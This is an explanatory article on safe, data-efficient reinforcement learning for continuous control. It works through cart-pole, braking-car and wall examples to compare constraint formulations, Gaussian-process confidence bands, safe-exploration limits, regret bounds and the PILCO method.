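# Data efficiency and safety in reinforcement learning for continuous control: what learning from few trials can and cannot guarantee

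## Learning a controller from few trials while staying within limits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trying actions and recording how much reward follows. In continuous control, the actions are physical quantities such as forces, voltages or steering angles, and the program must choose one many times a second. Engineers have traditionally designed controllers from a mathematical model of the machine. Learning is attractive when that model is incomplete. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot carrying a payload whose mass distribution is unknown.

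Each trial on a real machine takes time and wears the hardware, and some trials break the machine or injure a bystander. Work on data efficiency tries to reduce the number of trials, and work on safe reinforcement learning tries to limit the harm they do. These aims conflict because an untried action is often the most informative one, and also one that nobody can be sure is safe.

### A cart, a pole and a short track

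A standard small example is a cart on a track with a pendulum hinged to it. Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011), in *PILCO*, used a real one, with a 0.7 kg cart, a freely swinging 0.325 kg pendulum, and a horizontal force of up to 10 newtons in either direction. The controller had to swing the pendulum up and balance it with the cart in the middle of the track. Suppose the track ends at a steel buffer half a metre from the middle on each side.

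The state x of this system is four numbers: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. The action u is the force. A policy π is the rule that turns the state into an action, u = π(x, θ), where θ stands for its adjustable parameters; Deisenroth and Rasmussen's policy had 305 of them. A trial, or episode, is one run of a policy from start to end, say ten seconds with a new force fifty times a second, which makes 500 steps. The next state follows from the dynamics,

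x′ = f(x, u) + noise,

where f contains everything physical about the cart (masses, friction, gravity) and the noise covers small random disturbances. The learner does not know f.

A convenient reward for each state x is r(x) = exp(−‖x − x_target‖²/s²), which is 1 when the pole is upright and still over the middle of the track and falls towards 0 further away, at a rate set by the width s. (Deisenroth and Rasmussen minimise one minus this quantity, which is equivalent.) Policy search looks for the θ with the highest expected sum of rewards over a trial. This reward has no term for the buffers, so a policy that slams the cart into one loses some reward but can still have a higher expected total than a policy that avoids them, if it collects enough reward elsewhere.

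Data efficiency is measured by how many trials, or how many seconds of running, the search needs. Deisenroth and Rasmussen point out that the toy mountain car problem, in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, often takes tens, hundreds or even thousands of trials, which rules such methods out for cheap robots that wear out quickly. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues (2018), in *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers*, say that learning usually takes thousands of trials and aim instead for about a dozen trials and a few minutes. For the cart, a thousand ten-second trials take almost three hours of motion. Someone must also return the cart to the middle and let the pole come to rest before each trial, which adds more than eight hours at half a minute per reset. The cart could also hit the buffers during learning, because most methods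 begin with random actions. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that random exploration can carry the system into states that damage it or injure someone nearby.

### Learning with and without a model

Model-free learning changes the policy directly in response to the rewards. One common scheme adds a little randomness to each force, runs a batch of trials, and adjusts θ to make the forces that preceded high reward more likely. Another learns a value function, an estimate of the total reward still to come from each state, and picks actions that lead to high values. Neither needs an explicit model of f, so both apply to machines that nobody can describe with equations. But a trial's reward is only weak evidence about which actions helped. If the pole stayed up half a second longer this time, any of 500 pushes could have made the difference,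 so the learner has to average over many trials to distinguish the useful pushes from random variation.

Model-based learning fits a model, an approximation of f, to the recorded data and then uses it to search for a policy. Each step of a trial supplies one example of how a state and a force lead to a next state, so a single trial can give 500 useful examples even if the pole falls. The search can then try thousands of policies on the model without moving the cart. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, find that model-based methods usually learn more efficiently, though accurate models are hard to build.

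The weakness is model bias, which arises because the search treats the learned dynamics as the real ones. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, explain why this does the most harm when data are scarce. Many functions fit a handful of recorded transitions. If the learner picks one of them, its long-term predictions soon leave the region where it has data and become essentially arbitrary, with no indication that they are unreliable. A policy may then score very well in the model because of an error in it. Their remedy is a model that retains all the plausible functions and measures how much they disagree.

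### Gaussian processes and confidence bands

The usual model of this kind for small data sets is the Gaussian process, or GP, a probability distribution over functions. For the cart, the input z = (x, u) is five numbers and the output is the change in one state variable over one step, so four GPs cover the whole state. Before any data arrive, the GP encodes one belief: similar inputs give similar outputs. A kernel k(z, z′) says how similar. With a single input the common choice is

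k(z, z′) = α² exp(−(z − z′)²/2ℓ²),

where α² is the typical size of the function's variation and the length-scale ℓ says how far one can move before the output becomes unrelated. Given n recorded inputs and their outputs y, the prediction at a new input z has a mean and a variance:

m(z) = kᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − kᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k

Here k on its own is the list of similarities between z and the recorded inputs, K is the table of similarities among the recorded inputs, I is the identity matrix, and σₙ² is the variance of the measurement noise.

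For example, with α = 1, ℓ = 1, σₙ² = 0.01 and a single measurement of 0.5 at z = 0, the mean at z = 0 is 0.495 and the standard deviation σ is 0.10. One length-scale away, the mean drops to 0.30 and σ rises to 0.80. Three length-scales away, the mean is practically zero and σ is 1.00, as it would be with no data. Since the output is a change in state, a mean of zero is a best guess that the state will not change, here with very large uncertainty. With a fixed kernel, σ depends only on where the data lie, so a surprising measurement does not increase it.

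These two quantities give the confidence band m(z) ± β·σ(z), where β sets the width. With β = 2, the band in the example runs from 0.30 to 0.69 at the data point and from −1.29 to 1.89 one length-scale away. Safety arguments rely on this band because, if the true function lies inside it, a controller that stays within its limits for every function in the band also stays within them for the true function.

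A model is calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ, that proviso holds everywhere at once, meaning |f(z) − m(z)| ≤ β·σ(z) for all z. (For the cart, f here is the change in the state variable that the GP predicts.) This is a stronger requirement than the familiar "95% within two standard deviations", which applies to a single point. If the errors at a hundred well-separated points were independent, the chance that all hundred fell within two standard deviations would be under 1%. β therefore has to be larger than two to cover every point, and proofs usually derive it from an assumed limit on how complex f is relative to the kernel.

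Calibration also fails if the kernel is wrong for the machine. Deisenroth and colleagues choose the length-scales and noise level that make the recorded data most probable, which is sensible but can give poor values when there are only a few seconds of data. If all the data come from gentle motion near the middle of the track, the fitted length-scale may be long and the band narrow. When the cart then hits the buffer, its velocity reverses almost instantly, a jump that a smooth kernel treats as extremely unlikely. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) point out in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the guarantee of one method, which combines a GP with a safety check on each action, relies strongly on the GP being well calibrated.

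### Three meanings of "safe"

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to state a safety requirement. Three of them cover most of what people mean by a safe controller.

The most popular formulation limits the expected total of a cost c(x, u), which the designer defines separately from the reward. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost over a trial is at most d. This is called a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Wachi and colleagues attribute its popularity to convenience, because the cost adds up over a trial just as the reward does, so methods built for rewards need little change. A cumulative limit is natural for some problems. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use before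 it reaches a charger must stay below what its battery holds.

A chance constraint over the whole trial requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the state never enters the unsafe region. The third notion, the state-wise constraint, sets a limit that must hold at every time step, h(x_t) ≤ 0 for all t in the notation of *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Zhao and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that holds a glass and may let go only over a stable surface, because a single drop can break the glass even if the robot meets the limit on average.

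In this version of the cart example, the track has a line a little before each buffer. Each step the cart spends beyond a line has a cost of 1, and the expected total cost per trial must not exceed 1. Under policy A, the cart never crosses a line in nine of ten trials, but in the tenth it crosses one, hits the buffer and spends 8 steps beyond the line. Under policy B, the cart crosses a line in eight of ten trials, for a single step each time. The example assumes that each policy's ten trials reflect its true frequencies.

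| Requirement | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost at most 1 | 0.8: passes | 0.8: passes |
| At least 80% of trials wholly safe | 90%: passes | 20%: fails |
| Within the lines at every step | fails | fails |

Policy A has broken the machine, yet it is an acceptable solution to the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It also has the same expected cost as Policy B, which crosses the limit far more often but much less severely.

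The probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps (Boole's inequality), so an expected count of at most 0.05 guarantees that at least 95% of trials are wholly safe. The converse does not hold. A policy that is unsafe for 8 steps in one trial out of a hundred is safe in 99% of trials, but its expected count is 0.08, so the 0.05 limit would reject it. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) compares the two formulations and also concludes that a constraint with a suitable cost function can imply the probabilistic constraint, but that the two are not equivalent. They coincide in the special case where the trial stops at the first violation, because the undiscounted count is then either 0 or 1 and its expected value is the probability of a violation.

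Brunke and colleagues rank safety in three levels. The middle level requires each step to be safe with a given probability, which is much weaker than requiring the same probability for the whole trial. If each of 500 steps is safe with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the whole trial is safe only about 61% of the time. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) defines its problem as satisfying the constraints at every step, but it aims to guarantee only that they are satisfied in expectation. If the noise in the dynamics is Gaussian, no policy can guarantee a strict limit at every step, because the noise is unbounded and can, very rarely, push the cart past any limit. A guarantee of safety at every step must therefore either assume bounded noise or hold only with high probability.

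### Safe at the end, or safe all the way

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as respecting safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", so a method can meet the definition without being safe during learning. Learning produces a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, …, πₙ, and Zhao and colleagues separate methods that require only the last policy to be safe from methods that require every policy to be safe. Only the second kind offers safe exploration. The first kind may be enough for a controller that learns in simulation and then moves to the machine. If the controller learns on the machine itself, an earlier policy such as π₃ can damage the machine, and a guarantee that covers only πₙ does not protect against this.

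Wachi and colleagues observe that algorithms that constrain cumulative cost mostly aim for safety after convergence, while those meant to be safe during training typically use limits at each step. According to Zhao and colleagues, methods that must stay safe throughout training explore less of the state space and need either considerable prior knowledge or a safe policy to start from.

A strong guarantee for each policy can still leave a substantial risk over a whole course of learning. If each of fifty trials has a 1% chance of a crash, the chance of at least one crash is about 39%. Similarly, the probability that Mestres and colleagues attach to their bound on violations during training falls linearly with the number of policy updates. Some authors therefore state the requirement for the whole learning process. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires constraints to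 hold with probability one even during training, and Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive high-probability guarantees for the entire learning run. *SafeExplorer* (2026) aims only to reduce falls while a simulated four-legged robot learns. It uses a recovery controller that can itself fail, and it does not claim to change what the finished policy can do.

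### Lost before the limit

A controller can satisfy a limit at the current step and still be unable to avoid violating it later. For example, a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall 20 metres ahead, and its only limit is that it must not touch the wall. Its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. Stopping from speed v with braking b takes a distance of v²/2b, which here is 25 metres. The car is within its limit now, but no available action can prevent a collision. With the brakes fully on, it hits the wall 1.4 seconds later at about 9 metres per second.

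The car can stop in time only if its distance to the wall, D, is at least v²/2b, its stopping distance under full braking. Under full braking, D and v²/2b shrink at the same rate, so a car that meets this condition continues to meet it until it stops. The states that meet the condition therefore form an invariant set, meaning that from every state in the set, some available control keeps the system in it forever. A safe learner has to keep the system inside an invariant set that lies wholly within the limits, and the system often reaches the boundary of that set long before it reaches the limit itself.

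The limits determine which states make a violation unavoidable. If the cart only has to avoid the buffers, it can brake and let the pole drop. If the pole must also stay up, the cart has to drive the way the pole is falling, and near the end of the track there is no room to do so. A cart close to the right-hand buffer with its pole tipping to the right may therefore be within both limits but unable to avoid breaking one of them.

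The boundary also depends on f, which the learner knows only through its model. Suppose the confidence band for the car's braking runs from 6 to 9 metres per second squared. A cautious controller has to plan with 6, so its stopping distance from 20 metres per second grows from 25 to just over 33 metres. More data can narrow the band and shorten that distance. But if the road is wet and the true figure is 5, the car needs 40 metres. At 35 metres from the wall, it is inside the computed safe set but can no longer stop in time, because the model was not calibrated.

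A planner that looks ahead a fixed time still needs an invariant set. If it checks only the next second, it finds no collision for the car 20 metres from the wall. Model predictive control repeatedly plans a short sequence of actions and applies the first. Brunke and colleagues describe how it handles this problem by requiring every plan to end in a terminal set of states, from which a known controller can safely take over.

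## Why learning fast tends to require risk, and what prior knowledge buys

A learner that must stay safe throughout training faces a circular problem. It may visit only states it can certify as safe, but it needs data to certify them, and it collects data only in the states it visits.

How much this matters depends on the machine. The car with uncertain brakes has to allow just over 33 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If the brakes grip equally well everywhere, the car can make an emergency stop half a kilometre from the wall, find that it decelerates at 8 metres per second squared, and allow 25 metres from then on, gaining about 8 metres of usable road at no risk. But if the grip varies from one metre of road to the next, the same test gives no information about the last 33 metres. The car can measure the grip there only by braking there, where poor grip means a collision.

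What a learner can find out safely therefore depends on how well measurements in one place predict what happens in another. The designer has to assume how well measurements inside the safe region predict what happens outside it, because experiments inside the region cannot test this.

### A safe zone that grows with the model

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, work out how far a learner can get under these conditions. Their system has no noise, so x′ = f(x, u) exactly, and the limit h(x) ≤ 0 must hold at every step indefinitely. The learner may start a run in any state but cannot end one just before a violation.

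An uncertain model F represents what the learner knows. For each state and action, it gives a set of possible next states, which must always contain the true one. This is stricter than the usual form of calibration, which allows some probability of error. Yang and colleagues use sets rather than probabilities because a limit that must always hold has to hold even for unlikely next states.

A feasible zone Z is a set of state-action pairs with two properties:

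- every state in Z respects the limit;
- for every pair (x, u) in Z, each next state in F(x, u) is a state for which Z also contains an action.

A learner that picks its actions from Z can therefore continue forever without a violation, whichever possible model is true. The states of Z form an invariant set, and Z also specifies which actions are allowed in each state. The union of all feasible zones under F is the largest feasible zone. It grows as F becomes less uncertain, because smaller sets of possible next states are easier to keep inside the zone.

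The condition for adding new pairs ΔZ to a zone Z follows the same pattern. The states in ΔZ must respect the limit, and every possible next state must be among the states of Z and ΔZ together. For the car, one candidate is "20 metres per second, 30 metres from the wall, brakes fully on". As long as the brakes might manage only 6 metres per second squared, the car might need 33 metres to stop, so the learner can't add the pair. Once the learner has raised the lower end of the band to 7, the car needs at most 28.6 metres, and the learner can add the pair along with the slower states the car passes through as it stops.

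Yang and colleagues prove that once the learner has reached the largest zone that F allows, the zone can grow only if the learner rules out a next state that F had allowed for at least one pair outside the zone. More precise knowledge of the pairs inside is not enough, because if F stayed the same at every pair outside, any ΔZ that failed the condition before would still fail it.

All the data, however, come from inside. They have to rule out something outside, and without an assumption that connects the two they never can, because a function that matches every measurement in the zone could still do anything at all beyond it. This is why nearly all methods for safe exploration assume some form of continuity. The common choice is a Lipschitz constant L, an upper bound on how fast f can change:

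‖f(z₁) − f(z₂)‖ ≤ L‖z₁ − z₂‖, where z = (x, u).

If the learner has seen which state z₁ leads to, then a pair at distance 0.1 from z₁ must lead to a state within 0.1·L of that one, and the learner can rule out all other states. Methods based on Gaussian processes instead rule out states by assuming a limit on how complex f is relative to the kernel.

### Edging towards a wall

A one-dimensional example shows how much depends on L. A wall stands at a = 1 and a machine starts at a = 0. In each trial the learner moves the machine to a new position and measures the margin g(a) = 1 − a exactly. It does not know this formula. It assumes only that the margin cannot shrink by more than L per unit of distance. From a measured position a, every position up to

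a + g(a)/L

is then certain to be safe, and the next trial goes to the far end of that range.

With L = 2, the first trial goes to 0.5 and the second to 0.75. Each trial halves the remaining distance, so after 10 trials the machine is within 0.001 of the wall. With L = 4, each trial leaves three quarters of the distance, and the same precision takes 25 trials. If the assumed constant is 10, it takes 66. The distance left after n trials is (1 − 1/L)ⁿ, so for large L the number of trials needed is roughly proportional to L.

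The true constant is 1, and a learner that knew this would reach the wall in a single trial. Assuming a constant twice as large adds nine trials. With L = 0.5, half the true value, the rule certifies every position up to a = 2, so the first trial goes through the wall and destroys the machine. The learner cannot detect this mistake beforehand because it has only one measurement, which is compatible with any slope.

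A stronger assumption can make learning both faster and safer. Suppose the learner assumes that the margin is a straight line. If it measures 1 at a = 0 and 0.9 at a = 0.1, it can calculate that the margin reaches zero at a = 1. Two measurements far from the wall are enough to locate it. The learner with L = 4 needs 25 trials because it assumes only a bound on the slope. The risk is now that the stronger assumption is wrong. If the margin is straight up to a = 0.8 and then drops steeply, the learner that assumes a straight line will crash.

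Exact measurements matter as well. If each reading may be off by up to 0.01, the learner has to subtract 0.01 from it before calculating the next step. Progress can then stop as much as 0.02 short of the wall, unless repeated readings average the error away. SafeOpt, a method for tuning controller parameters, uses much the same reasoning to expand its set of safe parameters from noisy measurements.

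### Where exploration stops

Yang and colleagues propose a procedure that alternates two steps. The learner first computes the largest feasible zone under its current model. It then measures every state-action pair in that zone and deletes from the model all next states that contradict the measurements or the Lipschitz constant. Yang and colleagues prove that the model never becomes less precise and the zone never shrinks. At equilibrium, when neither changes any more, the zone is the largest one feasible under the model, and the model is the most precise one obtainable from data in the zone. With finitely many states and actions, the procedure reaches this equilibrium after finitely many rounds.

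Some pairs outside the zone at equilibrium may also be safe, but the learner could confirm this only with data from outside the zone or with a stronger continuity assumption.

For a related reason, the learner cannot reach safe regions that are not connected to the starting region. Suppose the wall in the example is 0.2 thick and has free space behind it. The margin is then g(a) = |a − 1.1| − 0.1, which is still 1 − a on the near side and becomes positive again beyond a = 1.2. The learner certifies an unbroken range of positions from where it stands, so it would have to certify the wall before it could certify any position behind it. This never happens if L is at or above its true value. The general condition for expansion allows ΔZ to be separate from Z, but Yang and colleagues point out that exploration in practice grows through the boundary of the zone, so it usually ends in the connected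 part that contains the start. Exploring another part requires starting the system there.

They tested the procedure in simulation on small grids of states. One task was a double integrator, in which the action directly changes the velocity of an object on a line, and another was a pendulum. In both, except where noted in the table, the initial model was exact in a small patch around the resting state and uncertain everywhere else.

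| Setting | Rounds until it stopped | Share of the truly feasible zone found |
|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, L = 1.73 (the true value) | 8 | 100% |
| Double integrator, L = 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| Double integrator, L = 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| Double integrator, L = 1.73, no exact patch | 1 | 0.04% |
| Pendulum, L = 3 | 14 | 52.05% |
| Pendulum, L = 4 | 1 | 8.55% |

Too large a constant can stop the learner from expanding its zone, not just slow it down as the wall example suggests. On the double integrator, an overestimate of 16% left the learner with about a hundredth of the zone it could have had, because the model never became precise enough for the next expansion. The double integrator without an exact patch shows that much also depends on the first zone, since a learner that starts with an almost empty one has almost nothing to measure.

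Yang and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the pendulum's missing half. The true equilibrium may be that small, or their algorithm may have failed to delete some next states that it could have ruled out. Finding every such state would require solving a version of the clique problem, which has no known fast algorithm, so they use a faster test that misses some. On a third task, a unicycle steering around an obstacle, their algorithm found 95.78% of the zone without any exact patch.

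The learner broke no limits in these experiments, but for the double integrator Yang and colleagues tested only constants at or above the true value. A round also involves much more than one trial, since the learner measures every pair in its zone. The double integrator's full grid has 6,355 pairs.

They advise starting with an overestimate of an unknown constant and lowering it until the zone is large enough to be useful, without ever going below the true value. But the zone also grows when the constant falls below the true value, so a larger zone doesn't show that the constant is still high enough. They also describe estimating the constant statistically from the steepest changes in recorded data, which helps only if the recordings include the steepest parts, such as the cart's impact with a buffer.

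### The price of staying within a cost limit

The equilibrium describes where safe exploration ends, but not how much reward the learner loses before then. Researchers bound that loss using regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with the best policy that meets the cost limit. The results below are for constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) with finitely many states and actions and a cost limit d.

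Several earlier algorithms guarantee that regret over K trials grows no faster than √K, apart from logarithmic factors, but their total violation of the cost limit may grow at the same rate. Going from 100 trials to 10,000 then multiplies the bounds on both by ten. The average violation per trial shrinks, but the total harm can keep rising as long as learning continues.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, show that the learner can avoid violations altogether if it knows a strictly safe policy, meaning a policy π₀ whose expected cost c₀ is below the limit d. Their algorithm overestimates both the rewards and the costs of actions it has rarely tried, so these actions look attractive but also dangerous. It first repeats π₀ until even the overestimated cost of π₀ is less than halfway from c₀ to d. From then on,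 it runs the policy with the highest overestimated reward among those whose overestimated cost is at most d. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy it runs meets the limit, and regret still grows only as √K.

The price appears in the factor in front. With |S| states, |A| actions and H steps per trial, the leading term of the regret bound is

H³/(d − c₀) · √(|S|³|A|K).

The corresponding bound for one of the earlier algorithms, which does violate the limit, is H²√(|S|³|A|K). Guaranteeing zero violation therefore multiplies the bound by H/(d − c₀). The difference d − c₀ is the slack that the safe policy leaves, and the learner uses it to try actions whose cost it does not yet know. If the only known safe policy is already at the limit, the slack is zero and the bound becomes infinite.

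Liu and colleagues also treat the case in which a strictly safe policy exists but nobody knows which one it is. Their algorithm still needs the number c₀. It tightens the limit by an amount that shrinks as learning proceeds, and its total violation stays below a constant however many trials follow. This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because policies that stay below the limit offset those that exceed it. The total violation is the sum of expected cost minus d over all trials, counted only if it is positive. Ten policies that exceed the limit by 1 and ten that stay below it by 1 therefore add up to no violation, even if the first ten broke the machine.

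The constants are also very large. For a tiny problem with 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps per trial and a slack of 1, the leading term of the bound on total violation is H⁵|S|³|A|/(d − c₀)², or 200 million, ignoring logarithms and unstated constants. A single trial can add at most 10 to the total, so a learner could commit the maximum violation in every one of 20 million trials and still satisfy this bound. The regret bound for the zero-violation algorithm takes about 20 million trials to fall below the regret of a learner that never earns any reward. Both are worst-case bounds and real learners probably do far better, but the bounds offer no assurance to someone who can run only a dozen trials.

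Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the zero-violation guarantee to learners that trade off several rewards, and to limits on the expected cost at a single step. They too assume a known safe policy with known costs. At the start of each trial, their algorithm chooses at random between that policy and a new candidate, with probabilities that keep the expected cost of the mixture within the limit even if the candidate has the highest cost consistent with the data. Suppose the limit is 1, the safe policy costs 0.2 and the candidate might cost as much as 3. The algorithm then runs the safe policy with probability (3 − 1)/(3 − 0.2), or about 71%. The guarantee applies only to the mixture, so in the other 29% of trials the candidate runs from start to finish with an expected cost that may be three times the limit.

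If the designer knows the safe policy but not its cost, Li and colleagues let the learner repeat that policy until the measured slack clearly exceeds the statistical error. This preserves zero violation, but with 10 steps per trial, one cost limit, a measured slack of 1, a budget of 10,000 trials and a 5% chance of failure, their stopping rule requires about 6,100 trials before the learner tries anything new. If the designer knows neither the policy nor its cost, the learner must first search for a safe policy, and the guarantee weakens to a constant total violation.

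All of these results limit an expected cost, and policy A in the cart example met such a limit but still hit the buffer. The bounds also depend on the number of states, which is infinite for a real cart. Sample bounds for nonlinear continuous systems instead rely on assumptions about how smooth or complex f is.

### When a limit speeds up learning

Safety limits do not always slow learning down. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study a system with one position x and one action u,

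x′ = a·x + b·u + noise,

where the learner does not know the numbers a and b. It has to keep the position close to zero with little effort, so each step costs q·x² + r·u² for known weights q and r. The expected next position, a·x + b·u, must stay between a lower and an upper limit. If the noise is bounded, this is equivalent to a strict limit on the position itself, which Gaussian noise would rule out.

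Without a safety limit, the best possible regret over T steps grows as √T. With a limit, earlier algorithms achieved only T^(2/3), a rate that a rough calculation can explain. A learner that explores randomly for N steps adds regret proportional to N and estimates a and b with an error of about 1/√N. To be safe for every value of a and b still possible, it must then keep a distance from the limit proportional to this error, which adds regret at each of the T steps. The total, N + T/√N, is smallest when N is about T^(2/3), and the total then also grows as T^(2/3).

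Schiffer and Janson found that the safety limit can make much of this deliberate exploration unnecessary. Suppose a = b = 1, the limits are −1 and 1, and the controller normally applies u = −0.5x. At x = 1 it applies −0.5 and the next position is 0.5 on average, so the learner can infer that a − 0.5b = 0.5. Every other position gives the same equation, so the learner could follow this rule forever without being able to distinguish a = b = 1 from a = 1.2 and b = 1.4.

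Now the noise pushes the system to x = 3. The normal rule would apply −1.5 and give an expected next position of 1.5, which is beyond the limit. The controller therefore applies −2, which gives an average next position of 1 and a second equation, 3a − 2b = 1. With a = 1.2 and b = 1.4 the average would have been 0.8, so the learner can rule that pair out. Only a = b = 1 satisfies both equations. A real learner has to average over the noise and does not know exactly how hard to push, but the same principle applies: the limit forces the controller to depart from its usual rule, and these departures separate the effect of a from that of b.

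Schiffer and Janson call this "free exploration". They prove that the error in a and b then shrinks as 1/√t after t steps without added randomness. The extra loss from caution at step t is also about 1/√t, which adds up to roughly √T over T steps, the same rate as without a limit.

For this to work, the theorem requires a constant probability that a single disturbance carries the position from one limit past the other, into the region where the controller has to intervene. In the example, that takes a disturbance of at least 3. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 produces one about once in 740 steps. That satisfies the theorem, but a learner that relied on such disturbances alone would wait a long time for each one. Without this condition, their first paper guarantees only T^(2/3).

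Schiffer and Janson (2025), in the second part of *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, remove the condition by treating two cases separately. The learner first explores for about √T steps with a known safe controller and small random pushes. It then checks whether the noise is large enough for the limit to matter. If so, it relies on free exploration. If not, the limit barely changes the problem, so the learner uses the best unconstrained controller with an occasional correction. For T = 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithms, the first phase takes 100 steps and leaves an error of about 0.1. Corrections are then needed in at most a tenth of the steps, and each adds about 0.1 to the regret, for a total of at most about 100, or √T. In both cases, regret grows as √T relative to the best controller that follows a linear rule except where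 the limit forces a correction.

This result still depends on prior knowledge. The algorithm is given a range that contains a and b, the distribution of the noise, and a starting controller that keeps the expected position inside the limits with a small margin. Without any such knowledge, a learner cannot guarantee safety. It can safely do nothing at x = 0, but the first disturbance moves the system away from there, and whatever action the learner then takes, some values of a and b put the expected next position outside the limits.

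Linearity also greatly reduces how much data the learner needs, because the same two numbers describe the system everywhere. What the learner measures at x = 1 also applies at x = 3, just as a learner that knows the margin is a straight line can locate the wall from two measurements. If the learner knows only a Lipschitz constant for the system, it may learn little about one part of the boundary from observations near another.

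The proofs also rely on the system being one-dimensional, so that a single action can always bring the expected position back inside the limits. The cart cannot do this because its motor has a maximum force, and a force changes the velocity before it changes the position. Schiffer and Janson acknowledge that in higher dimensions a return in one step may be impossible, and that with unbounded noise it is then unclear how to define safety. They expect their results to extend easily to systems that can return in one step and have symmetric limits. Whether √T regret is possible for every noise distribution in higher dimensions remains open.

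## Searching for a policy inside a learned model

The regret bounds above cover systems with finitely many states and a linear system with a single state variable. None of them applies to the cart and pole, which have four continuous state variables and nonlinear dynamics. Deisenroth and Rasmussen ask only how few trials a learner needs, and offer no such guarantee. Their method, PILCO (probabilistic inference for learning control), fits a Gaussian process (GP) to the recorded data, searches for a policy entirely inside that model, and uses the machine only to try out the result. Other researchers later used the same kind of model to estimate how dangerous a policy is before running it.

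### One cycle of PILCO

The learner starts by applying random forces to the cart and recording what happens. It then repeats five steps:

1. Fit the GPs for the state variables to all the data so far.
2. For the current policy parameters θ, predict a probability distribution over the state at every step of a trial.
3. Compute the expected total reward from these distributions, and its derivative with respect to θ.
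4. Change θ to raise the expected reward, and go back to step 2 until it stops rising.
5. Run the resulting policy on the machine for one trial, add the new data, and start again.

Step 2 is the difficult one. Given a known state and action, the GP returns a Gaussian distribution for the next state, so the second prediction has to start from a distribution instead of a point. *A Tutorial on Gaussian Process Learning-based Model Predictive Control* (2024) explains that the output is then generally no longer Gaussian, because a curved function distorts the bell shape of its input. PILCO handles this with moment matching. It computes the exact mean and variance of the output, replaces the output with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, and moves on to the next step.

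With the kernel from the earlier example, both quantities have closed formulas. For a single input with mean μ and variance v, the mean of the predicted change is

Σᵢ wᵢ · α²/√(1 + v/ℓ²) · exp(−(zᵢ − μ)²/2(ℓ² + v)),

where the zᵢ are the recorded inputs and the weights wᵢ are the entries of (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y. With v = 0 this is the ordinary GP mean. A larger v lowers and widens the influence of each data point. The variance of the change has two parts: the average of σ²(z) over the inputs that might occur, and the spread of the GP mean across those inputs.

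In that example, an input of exactly 0 gives a predicted change with mean 0.495 and standard deviation 0.10. If the input is instead uncertain, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the predicted change has mean 0.35 and standard deviation 0.67. Almost all of the extra variance comes from possible inputs far from the data point.

The new state is the old state plus the change, so its variance is the sum of their variances plus twice their covariance. The covariance reflects the effect of feedback. If the policy pushes the cart left whenever it is too far right, the state and the change are negatively correlated, which reduces the predicted variance.

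The expected reward at each step also has a formula. In one dimension, a state with mean μ and variance v earns on average

1/√(1 + 2v/s²) · exp(−(μ − x_target)²/(s² + 2v)).

Let s = 1. At the target, raising v from 0 to 1 lowers the expected reward from 1 to 0.58. Two units away, the same increase raises the expected reward from 0.02 to 0.15, because an uncertain state has some chance of being close to the target. The search therefore favours policies with uncertain outcomes early in learning, when every predicted state is far from the target, and policies with predictable outcomes near the target. This makes the learner explore without added randomness, but it also sends the machine to states where the model is least reliable.

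For step 3, PILCO applies the chain rule. The mean and variance at each step depend on θ and on the mean and variance one step earlier, so the learner can carry the derivatives forward from the start of the trial to the end. This gives the exact gradient of the approximate expected reward. A learner that estimates the gradient by sampling gets noisier estimates as the number of parameters grows, which matters for a policy with 305 parameters.

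### Few trials, but no protection

On the real cart, PILCO learned to swing up and balance the pole in at most ten trials, totalling 17.5 seconds of motion. By Deisenroth and Rasmussen's comparison, every other method published as of 2011 that learned the task from scratch needed at least ten times as much data. For a cart with two linked pendulums, PILCO learned a policy with 1,816 parameters in 20 to 30 trials, or 60 to 90 seconds of motion.

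They also simulated a robotic unicycle with 12 state variables. After about 20 trials, it stayed upright in roughly 93% of 1,000 test runs. Those trials added up to only 20 to 30 seconds, partly because a trial ended when the unicycle hit the ground, so a short learning time can include many falls. In the five random trials at the start, the unicycle fell quickly.

To test how much the model's uncertainty contributes, they repeated a simulated cart-pole task using only the GP's mean, and learning failed. The initial data contained no states near the target. Away from the data, the mean reverts to predicting no change in state, and without the variance the learner treated this prediction as certain. This is the model bias described earlier, and keeping the variance was enough to overcome it on this task.

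PILCO can still converge to a policy that is only locally optimal. If the reward is very narrow and no predicted distribution reaches the target, the gradient is zero and the search stops.

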